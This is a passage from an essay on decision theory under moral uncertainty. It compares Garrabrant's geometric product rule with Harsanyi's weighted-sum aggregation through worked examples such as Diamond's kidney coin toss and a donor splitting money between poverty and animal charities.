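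Diamond rejected independence for society's preferences but accepted that individuals should follow it in their own affairs. The economist Amartya Sen similarly objected in 1970 that if society follows the axiom, only the final result matters, not how society reached it. Harsanyi replied that people who act for society should meet higher standards of rationality than people who act for themselves. Sen answered that a higher standard of rationality need not mean the independence axiom, as *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (Hosoya, 2023) reports.

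Bradley and Stefánsson point out in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that someone who prefers the toss also has to give up state dominance, a weaker principle than independence. State dominance requires indifference between two options whose results are equally good however chance turns out. If it doesn't matter which patient gets the kidney, heads and tails both lead to results as good as giving it to the first patient outright, so state dominance implies that the toss is no better than doing that. Giving up both principles is more serious than giving up independence alone, because many people who doubt independence still accept state dominance.

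Bradley and Stefánsson illustrate the drawback with a case in which tossing the coin uses up a little of the good. The product rule can recommend the toss anyway. Suppose a coin toss between James's lopsided grant and its reverse takes 1,000 dollars from each cause in fees. The two possible results score 35.6 and 22.5, but the toss scores 49. James would choose the toss over the lopsided grant, which scores 37.4 without the fees, even though he ranks both possible results below that grant.

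Bradley and Stefánsson still think the preference for tossing is reasonable. In their view, chances are valuable in themselves and have diminishing value, so a half-chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. Spreading chances evenly then does more good than giving them all to one person. They leave open whether to express this by dropping state dominance or by including the chances people had in the description of each outcome. With the second approach, the preference might not break any axiom.

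*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) contains a well-known version of the example. A mother has one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. After the toss, she can either give the treat to the child who won or toss again. If tossing was better before, it seems that she should toss again, and go on tossing forever.

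Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a second toss would make the procedure unfair. If the mother tosses again whenever the first toss comes up heads, the child who was to win on heads now needs two heads in a row. That child's chance of getting the treat falls to one quarter, and the other child's rises to three quarters.

This answer relies on chances the children had in the past. Machina accepts that such chances can matter, and so gives up both independence and the assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Decision theorists call this second assumption consequentialism, which is different from the moral theories of that name.

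Drawing lots has some appeal apart from the value of chances. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial thought the crew should have drawn lots, partly because this was the only way to guard against partiality. That concern gives James little reason to use a lottery, because his own credences set the odds and any bias in them carries over.

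### An axiomatic theory with a preference for tossing

Diamond's example is a reason to reject independence, but it doesn't supply a replacement. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, do. They assume that every individual maximizes expected utility and that society's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. They also assume that society prefers one option to another if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. In place of independence, they give society two conditions:

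- Mixture symmetry: if society is indifferent between two options, it is also indifferent between a lottery over them and the same lottery with the probabilities swapped.
- Randomization preference: if society is indifferent between two options but some people prefer the first and others the second, a fair coin toss between them is better than either.

Anyone who accepts independence already accepts mixture symmetry, because independence makes every lottery over two equally good options equally good. Randomization preference contradicts independence. Epstein and Segal prove that society satisfies all their conditions exactly when it ranks options by a certain kind of quadratic function of people's expected utilities. One family of these functions, for two people with positive utilities, is

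$$\lambda\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2) + 2u_1u_2$$

where $\lambda$ is at least 0 and less than 1. When $\lambda$ is 0, this ranks options by the product $u_1u_2$. If $\lambda$ reached 1, the formula would become $(u_1+u_2)^2$, which ranks them by the sum. For two people with equal weights, the product and the sum are therefore the two ends of a scale.

The scale measures how much society dislikes inequality. The formula ranks options by the square of average utility minus $(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ times the variance. For the product, this multiplier is 1. In Boston, for example, Alice and Bob have an average utility of 3.5 and a variance of 2.25, so the product rule gives it a score of $3.5^2 - 2.25 = 10$. Any value of $\lambda$ below 1 favours Diamond's coin toss, so a person who accepts Diamond's argument has a reason to reject the sum but needs a further reason to choose the product.

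The theorem also doesn't cover James's case. With unequal credences, or with more than two views, the product is no longer quadratic and can violate mixture symmetry. James's two buildings tie at 0, so mixture symmetry would make the 60/40 lottery as good as a 40/60 lottery, but their products are 0.51 and 0.47. Epstein and Segal defend mixture symmetry by arguing that indifference shows the competing claims balance, so favouring one side in the lottery would be biased. James's tie doesn't show that the claims balance, because the buildings tie only because each leaves one view with nothing, and he still has more confidence in the poverty view.

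Epstein and Segal use the product itself to show how a society with these preferences can keep to a plan. Two people have one indivisible unit of health to allocate, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each person's expected value is then 7, so the product is 49.

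Suppose the first person wins the toss. If society now recalculated the product, it would give both units of money to the loser, because $10 \times 3 = 30$ is more than $12 \times 2 = 24$. But if it still counts the outcome that didn't happen, in which the first person would have had 2 and the second 12, the original plan keeps its product of 49. Giving the loser all the money would lower the product to 45, because the two people's expectations would be 6 and 7.5.

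Epstein and Segal build this into a new welfare function for use after the toss, $u_1u_2 + 12u_1 + 2u_2$. Their approach then gives less weight to people who would have done better if chance had gone the other way. By the same reasoning, Alice and Bob go to Atlanta after the California job falls through, because Bob's large expected gain from California reduces the weight of his preference for Boston.

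### The 2025 restatement and its difficulties

Garrabrant has described the posts on geometric rationality as a collection of related ideas without much solid theoretical grounding. The 2025 LessWrong post *unpacking geometric rationality* tries to rebuild the position from simpler parts. It starts with agents that each maximize expected utility, has them bargain by Nash's method, and adds exponents for agents with more votes. The resulting team acts as a single agent that follows the product rule.

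The post's author interprets independence as requiring an agent to make the same decision in a given situation however it got there. An agent that follows the product rule has to remember what it was planning. The author thinks Alice and Bob choose wisely, but doesn't think anyone can prove that dropping independence is right. One can only compare what each kind of agent would do and judge which seems wiser.

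Remembering the plan could be very demanding. A newly discovered possibility can reverse the agent's ranking of two options it already knew about, as the California job did, and can keep affecting the choice after it disappears. The restatement suggests that this may be intractable. Garrabrant appeals to updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning how things turned out, but the restatement leaves open whether this solves the problem.

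An agent also has to decide how far back to look. If James counts the vaccination job he nearly got last week, he might also have to count one he nearly got ten years ago. Epstein and Segal's theory leaves the same question open. Their method updates the weights after each chance event, but they don't specify how to choose the starting time or the starting weights.

Another difficulty is that two teams bargaining as units don't generally reach the result their members would reach together, according to the restatement. Garrabrant had hoped that the same rule would work at every scale. Suppose one plan gives the first team a product of 9 and the second team 16, while another plan gives them 15 and 9. Multiplying everyone's satisfactions together favours the first plan, by 144 to 135. But if the teams bargain as units, and their products without a deal would be 4 and 1, the rule multiplies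 their gains over those levels. The second plan then wins, with $11 \times 8 = 88$ against $5 \times 15 = 75$ for the first. If James first settled disputes among his religious views and then had them bargain as a bloc with his secular ones, he might act differently than if all the views bargained at once. Larger groups also make it harder to set the zero points, because what a party could get without a deal depends on who else would cooperate with it.

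The rule can also spread an agent's efforts too thinly. The restatement gives the example of an agent made of ten parts, each of which cares about a single thing, such as dollars, bananas or pearls. If the agent can get only one of these at a time and the parts have equal weight, it may choose among the ten at random, even if it could get far more of one than another. Garrabrant's remedy is to add within some groups of preferences, where fairness isn't needed, and to multiply only between groups. The restatement says a theory without this boundary would be better, but doesn't offer one.

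## The case for the weighted sum: Harsanyi's theorem and its successors

Diamond aimed his coin toss at a theorem, and that theorem is still the main argument for adding. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved it for the members of a society, but the mathematics is the same for moral views. For James, it has three premises:

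- Each moral view ranks prospects in a way that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- James's overall ranking satisfies them too.
- James respects ex ante Pareto. In the form the theorem needs, he is indifferent between two prospects that are equally good on every view, and he prefers one prospect to another if it is better on some view and worse on none.

If all three hold, there are positive weights $a_i$ such that James ranks prospects by

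$$\sum_i a_i E[u_i]$$

The product rule doesn't have this form, so anyone who wants to use it has to reject one of the premises.

In 1955 Harsanyi assumed only the part of the Pareto condition that concerns indifference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, note that this part is enough for a weighted sum but allows negative weights, so James could satisfy it while preferring whatever was worst on the animal view. The part that concerns preference rules this out. Harsanyi's reason for the condition was that a society has no interests apart from those of its members. The parallel idea for James is that nothing counts morally unless it counts on some view he takes seriously.

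### How the proof works

By the Pareto condition, James is indifferent between any two prospects with the same expected score on every view. The value of a prospect to him is therefore some function $F$ of its list of expected scores.

Independence then fixes the shape of $F$. An agent who satisfies the four axioms values a lottery at the average of its prizes' values, weighted by their probabilities. The lottery's expected score on each view is also an average. So for any two lists of scores $x$ and $y$, and any probability $\lambda$,

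$$F(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) = \lambda F(x) + (1-\lambda) F(y)$$

A function with this property has no curvature, so it is a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant. The constant is the same for every prospect, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a more concrete version of the argument, which James's two buildings can illustrate. Suppose a larger budget could pay for both. One lottery has a half chance of buying both buildings and otherwise buys neither. Another uses a coin to decide which charity gets a building. On each view, both lotteries offer a half chance of full satisfaction, so the Pareto condition makes James indifferent between them. Writing $V$ for the value he gives to a final result, and averaging over each lottery, gives

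$$V(1,1) + V(0,0) = V(1,0) + V(0,1)$$

If we set $V(0,0)$ to 0, the value of buying both buildings is the sum of the values of buying each one alone. The same holds for partial satisfaction, because a result that satisfies the poverty view to degree 0.3 is as good on that view as a 30% chance of satisfying it fully.

The two versions of the product rule violate different premises of this argument. The ex ante product scores both lotteries at 0.5, so it ranks them equally. But it doesn't score a lottery at the average of its prizes, since either building alone scores 0. The ex post product does take that average, so it scores the first lottery at 0.5 and the second at 0, although they are equally good on every view.

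The building argument assumes that any result for one view can occur together with any result for another. Harsanyi's proof relied on roughly this assumption, but he stated it only in 1992, after the philosopher Michael Resnik pointed it out. The theorem holds without it, but the weights may not be unique. If two of James's views always gave the same scores as each other, for instance, his choices would reveal their total weight but not how he divided it between them.

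### A coin that is better on every view

The ex post product can conflict with Pareto even when every view gets some satisfaction. Suppose James has equal credence in two views and must choose between a sure option, which gives each view a satisfaction of 1, and a fair coin toss, which gives them 1.7 and 0.5 on heads and 0.5 and 1.7 on tails. The coin toss has an expected satisfaction of 1.1 on each view, so it is better than the sure option on both. But its weighted product is $\sqrt{1.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.92$ however the coin lands, so the ex post product favours the sure option, which has a product of 1.

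| | Coin, before the toss | Either result | Sure option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Ex ante product | 1.1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Ex post product | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1 |

Under the ex post product, James takes the sure option. He could give up any amount of expected satisfaction this way. If the coin gave 100 to one view and 0.009 to the other, its expected satisfaction would be about 50 on each view, but the sure option would still have the higher ex post product, 1 against 0.95.

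The ex ante product makes him toss the coin, but it also makes him prefer a gamble to an option that he ranks above both of the gamble's possible results. Only the weighted sum, with the views' scores in the same units, avoids both problems.

Some philosophers reject ex ante Pareto for people because a gamble that looks good for everyone beforehand may be certain to turn out badly for someone. A patient who loses the coin toss, for example, goes without a kidney. This objection is weaker when applied to James's moral views. If he thinks that exactly one of them is correct, then the coin toss was the better bet according to the correct view, whichever it is.

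*Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018) uses a simpler case to defend a similar principle. Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She is fairly confident that animal welfare has no moral value, which would make the two dishes equally good, but she isn't certain. The risotto is better on one view and worse on none, so it seems clearly wrong for her to order the foie gras. A defender of the product rule is therefore better off keeping ex ante Pareto and rejecting independence.

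### Deciding before or after the uncertainty resolves

Harsanyi's theorem is about how to rank prospects. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, reached a similar conclusion by considering when people choose.

Suppose a foundation will toss a coin next week. If it lands heads, the foundation will double every gift to poverty charities, and if it lands tails, every gift to animal charities. James has his usual 100,000 dollars and credences of 0.6 and 0.4. If he waits for the toss and then applies the product rule, he will split the money 60/40 either way, because doubling a view's satisfactions doesn't change the split. The satisfactions will be 120 and 40 after heads, or 60 and 80 after tails. Before the toss, the expected satisfactions are therefore 90 on the poverty view and 60 on the animal view.

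If he applies the same rule before the toss, to plans that cover both outcomes, he will choose to give everything to whichever cause the foundation doubles. That plan has an expected satisfaction of 100 on each view, so it is better on both. The weighted sum leads to the same plan whether he applies it before or after the toss. After heads, a thousand dollars adds 1.2 to the sum if it goes to poverty and 0.4 if it goes to animals. After tails, it adds 0.6 if it goes to poverty and 0.8 if it goes to animals.

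Myerson considers rules that pick a result from any set of available results. Each set includes all mixtures of its members, and someone can always be given less. A rule is linear if, when chance will decide which of two sets is available, planning ahead leads to the same expected results as waiting to find out. Myerson proved that any linear rule that satisfies a Pareto condition is utilitarian, meaning that it always maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights.

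This is a stronger requirement than sticking to one's plans. *Catastrophic Risk and Egalitarian Principles for Risk Transfer Mechanisms* (Prettenthaler 2008) shows the difference with a society of two people who face a 5% risk of disaster and care only about whoever is worse off. If the society judges plans by each person's expected utility, it plans not to redistribute after a disaster. But if disaster leaves one person with 1,000 and the other with 400, it will prefer a relief programme that gives both 500. If it had judged plans by their final results from the start, it would have planned for relief and kept to that plan.

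The ex post product works the same way. James would plan a 60/40 split before the foundation's toss and still want it afterwards. His choices would be consistent, but worse in expectation on both views. Myerson's theorem therefore doesn't show that a non-utilitarian agent must change its mind. Whether an agent that uses the ex ante product loses anything over a series of choices depends on how it treats its earlier plans.

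Myerson also considered a weaker condition, concavity, under which no one does worse by planning ahead than by waiting. Together with Pareto and Nash's condition about removing unchosen deals, concavity allows only utilitarian rules and egalitarian ones, which equalize people's gains. Myerson remarks, in a passage Prettenthaler quotes, that timing would never cause a dispute under a concave rule, because everyone would agree to plan ahead.

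Under the product rule, Alice and Bob can disagree about when to decide. If they wait to hear about the California job before choosing a fallback, and can use lotteries, they will choose a two-thirds chance of Boston. Calculated before they hear, Bob's expected satisfaction is then 8.8 and Alice's is about 2.13. If they decide now, they will choose Atlanta, and the figures are 8.4 for Bob and 2.4 for Alice, so Bob would rather wait and Alice would rather decide now.

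### Harsanyi's reply to Diamond and Sen

Harsanyi returned to the fairness objection in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975), twenty years after the theorem. Diamond and Sen had claimed that the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, doesn't apply to social decisions. Under this principle, if two options have the same result in some event, that result shouldn't affect the choice between them. Harsanyi denied that people who choose for others are exempt from Bayesian rationality, the standard that the axioms describe. He also argued that treating artificial randomization as morally valuable would lead to very counterintuitive policies.

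By the sure-thing principle, Alice and Bob should choose the same fallback whether or not there was a chance of California. Garrabrant denies this. Harsanyi's reply won't persuade someone who doubts that the axioms are requirements of rationality. But Diamond made an exception only for society, and James is one individual making his own decision. By Diamond's standard, he should satisfy independence unless his moral views have claims on him the way patients have claims to a kidney.

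### Treating moral doubt like factual doubt

MacAskill and Ord argue for the weighted sum without using Harsanyi's theorem. Expected utility theory is the standard way to handle factual uncertainty, and they think it should also be the default for moral uncertainty. Nobody uses different decision theories for biological and historical facts, or for necessary and contingent truths, so they think an exception for moral claims would be arbitrary. Applying expected utility theory to moral views produces the weighted sum.

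MacAskill and Ord argue that we can assign probabilities to moral views even if moral truths are necessary and a false view therefore has no real chance of being correct. They compare this to a bet that pays 10 dollars if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit is also a matter of necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of 0.1 that it is a 7 and be willing to pay one dollar for the bet.

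MacAskill and Ord also describe Sophie, who is sure that it is wrong to eat an animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which attributes make something a person. If the two kinds of doubt required different rules, she might have to put a lot of effort into finding out which kind she had before deciding what to eat, which MacAskill and Ord find bizarre.

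Under the product rule, the right choice can depend on whether a doubt is factual or moral, even when the probabilities and scores are the same. Suppose James could fund a project to improve the lives of farmed shrimp. It scores 10 if shrimp matter and 1 if they don't, and he thinks there is a 40% chance that they do. A safer project scores 4 either way. If he doubts whether shrimp feel pain, the shrimp project has an expected score of $0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 1 = 4.6$, which is more than 4, so he should choose it. If he knows what shrimp feel but doubts that it counts morally, he is uncertain between two moral views. The shrimp project then has a product of $10^{0.4} \times 1^{0.6} \approx 2.5$, which is less than 4, so he should choose the safer project.

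This argument supports treating factual and moral uncertainty alike, but it doesn't establish independence. MacAskill and Ord say that if some other theory, such as Lara Buchak's risk-weighted version of expected utility, is correct for factual uncertainty, people should use it for moral uncertainty too. Someone who rejects independence for all gambles could therefore accept the argument and still not maximize the weighted sum. The product rule is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it takes an ordinary expectation over facts but a weighted product over moral views.

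The argument does give a reason to use credences as the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem does not. Harsanyi had used a similar idea for people in another theorem, in which an impartial observer ranks prospects as if equally likely to take each person's place, with that person's tastes. If moral views replace the people and James's credences replace the equal chances, the observer maximizes the credence-weighted sum. But the observer must be able to compare Ann's satisfaction with Bob's, and James must be able to compare what is at stake on different views. MacAskill and Ord limit their claim to cases where such comparisons are possible.

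### Where the weights come from

The 1955 theorem doesn't connect the weights to credences. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, a person's weight is the value of giving that person the best result while everyone else gets the worst. For James, the weight of the animal view is the value he puts on satisfying that view alone. Suppose his choices show that he gives his two views equal weight, although his credence is 0.6 in the poverty view and 0.4 in the animal view. He may be ignoring his credences, or he may think that a unit on the animal view is worth 1.5 units on the poverty view. Both explanations are consistent with the theorem, because any positive weight equals a credence multiplied by some exchange rate.

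Harsanyi thought that a rational person must act as if they made comparisons between people, even when they lack the information to do so objectively, just as they must act as if they assigned probabilities. If he is right, James can't avoid having an exchange rate by refusing to name one, because his choices will imply a rate as long as he satisfies the axioms and respects ex ante Pareto.

The theorem also concerns only one set of views at a time, so the weights could change whenever a view's scores changed. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proved a version that covers every possible set of scores. This version adds the condition that the ranking of two prospects depends only on their own scores, and the same weights then apply to every set.

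One way to construct a common scale is to rescale each view so that its worst result scores 0 and its best scores 1. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) describes this as an answer to the question Harsanyi left open. Economists call the rule that sums these rescaled scores relative utilitarianism. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens showed in 1999 that it is the only rule satisfying a set of axioms that are roughly weaker versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting.

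This method can give strange results if James applies it only to the options in front of him. When he has two grants to choose between and two views that disagree about which is better, each view's preferred grant scores 1 and the other scores 0. The grant preferred by the view with the higher credence then always has the larger weighted sum, even if vastly more is at stake according to the other view.

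Adding an option that James would never choose can also change his decision. Suppose a third project would set the fight against poverty back by as much as the poverty grant would advance it, and do nothing for animals. The poverty view's scale now runs from 0 for the harmful project to 1 for the poverty grant, so the animal grant scores 0.5 on it instead of 0. The poverty grant still has a weighted sum of 0.6, but the animal grant now has $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$, so James switches to the animal grant.

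Another method gives every view's scores the same variance, and it can produce a different ranking from the range method. Suppose James has ten possible grants. Five score 100 on the poverty view and 0 on the animal view, one scores 0 on the poverty view and 100 on the animal view, and four score 0 on both. The ranges are equal, so the range method leaves poverty ahead by 0.6 to 0.4. But the standard deviation is 50 on the poverty view and 30 on the animal view, because only one grant scores above 0 on the animal view. Dividing each view's scores by its standard deviation puts the animal grant ahead by 1.33 to 1.2.

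If James fixes the scale once, over every outcome he could ever face, the options on offer no longer affect it. But he then has to decide which outcomes to include and how bad the worst of them is on each view, which is no easier than finding a zero point for the product rule.

### Views that don't fit the theorem

Harsanyi's theorem adds up utilities that represent how each view ranks gambles. Sen objected that these utilities needn't measure how much good an outcome contains. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of well-being. Two people with 5 units of well-being each then have a higher total utility than one with 10 and one with none, although total well-being is the same. A rule that adds utilities can therefore favour equality, provided people are averse to risk.

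The same applies to James. If each of his views valued a gamble by the expected logarithm of satisfaction, the weighted sum would rank sure outcomes as the product rule does. The coin that gives 1.7 and 0.5 would then be worse than the sure option on both views, so there would be no conflict with Pareto. Under the theorem, James can favour even splits only as far as his views' own attitudes to risk support them.

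Hosoya proves that if utilities measuring the strength of an improvement also add up across people, under conditions that seem as mild as Harsanyi's, then they must coincide with the utilities that represent choices among gambles. The two kinds of utility seem unrelated, so Hosoya suspects that one of Harsanyi's axioms is stronger than it looks.

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. This is reasonable if James applies his own factual beliefs to every moral view, but some outlooks combine moral and factual beliefs, as religions often do. Brandl reports Mongin's 1995 result for groups whose members differ in both probabilities and utilities. If the members and the group all maximize expected utility and the group respects Pareto, the group's preferences must be those of one member. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe this as a clash between ex ante and ex post standards,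 which are compatible when the probabilities are given but not when people disagree about them.

But people can agree for incompatible reasons. In an example of Brandl's, a bet is worth 1 to one person if an event happens and 1 to another if it doesn't. The first thinks the event is 90% likely and the second thinks it is 10% likely, so each expects 0.9. A sure alternative is worth 0.9 to the first and 0.8 to the second. Given their own beliefs, neither prefers the alternative, but both would if they shared any probability between 20% and 90%. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler therefore applied Pareto only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. The group then adds its members' utilities and averages their beliefs.

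Other moral views violate the axioms. A view that ranks no amount of money above a life violates continuity, and one with no exact exchange rate between hens and fish violates completeness. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) extends the theorem to incomplete rankings. In its model, each party has a set of utility functions and ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if all the functions do.

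Earlier work showed that, under the usual Pareto condition, each of the group's functions must be a weighted sum of functions from the members, but the group could still ignore some of the members' functions. Kurata and Nakamura add the requirement that if no member ranks one prospect at least as high as another, the group doesn't either. As long as all the functions agree about at least one pair of outcomes, every combination of members' functions must then appear in the group's set as a weighted sum. So James couldn't settle the animal view's uncertainty about hens and fish by picking one exchange rate and discarding the rest. Kurata and Nakamura's model still assumes independence.

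McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, do not assume independence, completeness or continuity. They start from one ranking of the prospects a person could face. This ranking applies to everyone, so it already includes comparisons between people. Together with three axioms related to Pareto and impartiality, which are weaker than Harsanyi's, it determines exactly one ranking for society. That social ranking is utilitarian in character and indifferent to whether people have equal chances or equal results, so giving up independence is not enough to justify Diamond's coin toss.

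McCarthy and colleagues also prove that a strong form of Pareto, combined with just one of their axioms, Two-Stage Anonymity, implies that society maximizes expected total utility. With equal weights and scores on a common scale, the ex ante product respects Pareto but doesn't maximize the total, so it must violate Two-Stage Anonymity. The dispute is therefore partly about what impartiality requires. Their result applies only to moral views that share a scale, but they have a separate generalization of Harsanyi's theorem for parties that can't be compared. It drops completeness and continuity but not independence.

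## The view that the conflict with independence is only apparent

James can use the product rule only if he gives up a premise of Harsanyi's theorem. Some critics of Garrabrant reply that James doesn't have to give up anything, because an ordinary agent with one suitable utility function would make the same sensible choices. If they are right, fairness needs no new standard of rationality, and nobody has to ask whether violating independence leaves an agent open to exploitation.

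The critics are right about many single decisions. When Alice and Bob plan on California with Atlanta as the fallback, their expected satisfactions are 2.4 for her and 8.4 for him. An agent that added their satisfactions, counting Alice's 3.5 times as much as Bob's, would choose the same plan. But if California had never been possible, the couple would choose Boston over Atlanta, and an agent that adds satisfactions does that only if it counts Alice's less than 1.5 times as much as Bob's. No single weight fits both choices, so the critics need another way to fit one utility function to both.

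### Counting the missed chance as part of the outcome

One reader of Garrabrant's post proposed letting the couple's utility depend on whether the job offer comes. In the reader's example, Atlanta, Boston and California are worth 0, 0.5 and 1 to Bob, and 0.3, 0 and 0 to Alice. (The comment attaches Alice's 0.3 to California instead of Atlanta, apparently by mistake.) The couple uses Bob's utilities if the offer comes and Alice's if it doesn't. With an 80% chance of the offer, a fallback of Atlanta has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.86$ and a fallback of Boston has 0.8, so the couple chooses Atlanta without violating independence.

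The reader thought this cleaner than the product rule, under which an agent's preferences depend on its own beliefs about probabilities. But the couple would choose Boston if there had never been an offer to wait for, and the function still favours Atlanta in that case because no offer comes. To match the product rule, the outcomes would have to include how likely the offer had been, which would make the couple's preferences depend on probabilities again. With the earlier numbers, Boston is the better fallback if California had a 10% chance, and Atlanta is if it had a 20% chance.

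The philosopher John Broome defended the general form of this move in 1991. He argued that if reasonable preferences seem to break an axiom, the description of the outcomes may have left out something that matters. In Diamond's kidney case, it left out unfairness. Suppose giving a patient the kidney is worth 1 if a fair toss decides who gets it and 0.8 if a doctor chooses. The toss is then worth 1 whoever wins, so preferring it is ordinary expected utility maximization.

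But redescribing outcomes in this way can make any preferences look consistent. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns but prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, Herb's preferences no longer form a cycle.

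Relabelling outcomes removes violations of independence just as easily. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, but prefers B to A as the fallback when there is a chance of C. If the fallbacks are relabelled "A after missing C" and "B after missing C", the two choices no longer share any outcomes, so the agent's preferences don't violate the axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry points out that expected utility theory then stops being a standard anyone could fail to meet. Relabelling would make the product rule satisfy independence, but it would do the same for every other rule.

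Broome restricted the relabelling so that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to climbing mountains. But he prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks turning down a climb to stay at home would be cowardly. If he is right, the cowardice makes staying at home worse, so he may treat it as a different outcome from staying at home when the alternative is Rome. Herb has no such justification for treating his outcomes as different.

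Filipović doubts that this restriction can settle which differences between outcomes justify a distinction. Suppose Maurice's reason is instead that he would feel silly spending the evening watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. The silliness justifies a distinction only if it makes the evening worse in a way that Maurice can rationally care about, and the restriction was supposed to tell us whether it does. If silliness does count, it is hard to say why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat in some company but not in other company shouldn't. Filipović would rather keep the original outcomes and accept that the requirements of rationality hold only in some domains.

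Even if the restriction works, it doesn't obviously help James. A patient who dies without having had a chance of the kidney has a complaint, and that plausibly makes the outcome worse. But on the animal view, only how animals fare matters, and they gain nothing from a chance that isn't realized. The missed chance is therefore not a loss on either of James's views. To count it as one, he would have to add a value found in neither view, which goes against the idea behind ex ante Pareto.

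Adding this kind of detail to outcomes also creates a technical problem. The theorems that derive a utility function from the axioms require the agent to rank a very rich set of prospects, including getting each outcome for certain. But no one could have "Atlanta after an 80% chance of California fell through" for certain from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same tension in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, where adding detail to the outcomes makes more of the required prospects nonsensical.

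In *Counterfactual Desirability*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) avoid this problem by starting from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which doesn't assume independence, and adding prospects about what would have happened, such as "Bob would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails". An agent who prefers Diamond's toss then maximizes a single function, which they call desirability. But that function is not an expected utility, and the agent still violates independence. So showing that an agent maximizes a single function is not enough to show that the conflict was only apparent.

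### Diminishing returns

A simpler explanation of James's 60/40 split is that he is using a weighted sum, and each extra dollar given to a cause does less good than the last. If returns are logarithmic, the weighted sum gives exactly the same split as the product rule, because the weighted value of an extra dollar is proportional to the credence in a view divided by the money its cause already has.

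Other curves give other divisions. If the value of an extra dollar to a cause that already has $x$ is proportional to $1/x^{\rho}$, the weighted sum divides the money in the ratio

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The logarithm is the case $\rho = 1$, and the square root considered earlier is $\rho = 1/2$. With $\rho = 2$, poverty's share is 55%. The exact match also depends on the exchange rate. If each unit of good on the animal view counts double, the weights become 0.6 and 0.8, and poverty's share falls to 43%, whereas under the product rule with constant returns it stays at 60%.

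James isn't the only donor, either, and what an extra dollar achieves depends on everything a cause receives. If other people already give 60 million dollars to poverty work and 10 million to animal work, the first dollar James gives to animals adds four times as much to the weighted sum as a dollar for poverty, since $0.4/10$ is four times $0.6/60$. His 100,000 dollars is far too little to close that gap, so he should give all of it to animals. Diminishing returns can explain why a foundation that dominates its field splits its money, but not why an ordinary donor does. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also think it at least arguable that returns are constant in some cases where people still feel strongly inclined to split.

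The two explanations also disagree about lotteries. Consider again the coin toss between giving 90,000 dollars to poverty and 10,000 to animals, and the reverse. With constant returns, the product rule ranks the toss level with an even split. With logarithmic returns, the toss has an expected score on each view of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log 90 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 10 = \log 30$$

which is what the view would get from a sure 30,000 dollars. An adding James would give up as much as 40,000 dollars of his budget to avoid the toss.

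People's intuitions here seem to favour adding. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that most people who want to split the pot would be just as happy to flip a weighted coin for all of it, as the product rule implies they should be. They infer that either returns do diminish in these cases or splitting isn't better. They also consider the defence that if many donors each flipped a coin, the causes would end up with roughly proportional shares anyway. They reply that this relies on a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem among donors, which should be dealt with later.

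Logarithmic returns have their own drawback. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the animal grant is lost and animals get nothing. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the expected score is minus infinity, just as if the grant were certain to be lost. The essay *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* notes that such an agent violates continuity, another of the four axioms. The product rule takes the expectation first, so the animal view's satisfaction only falls from 40 to 39.6.

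The same essay argues that multiplying isn't just adding with a different utility function. Two people can agree on how good every outcome is and still rank gambles differently, because one takes an ordinary average and the other a geometric one. A comment on the LessWrong version, *Should we maximize the geometric expectation of utility*, rejects the distinction on the grounds that utility is by definition whatever function an agent's behaviour maximizes the ordinary expectation of. StrivingForLegibility (2024), in *Expected Utility, Geometric Utility, and Other Equivalent Representations*, also treats the two as ways of representing the same preferences. With a single utility function and an average taken only over chance, as in Kelly betting, it makes little difference which description is used. But the product rule sometimes ranks a lottery strictly above all of its prizes, and no utility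 function over final results can reproduce that.

### Compensation between views

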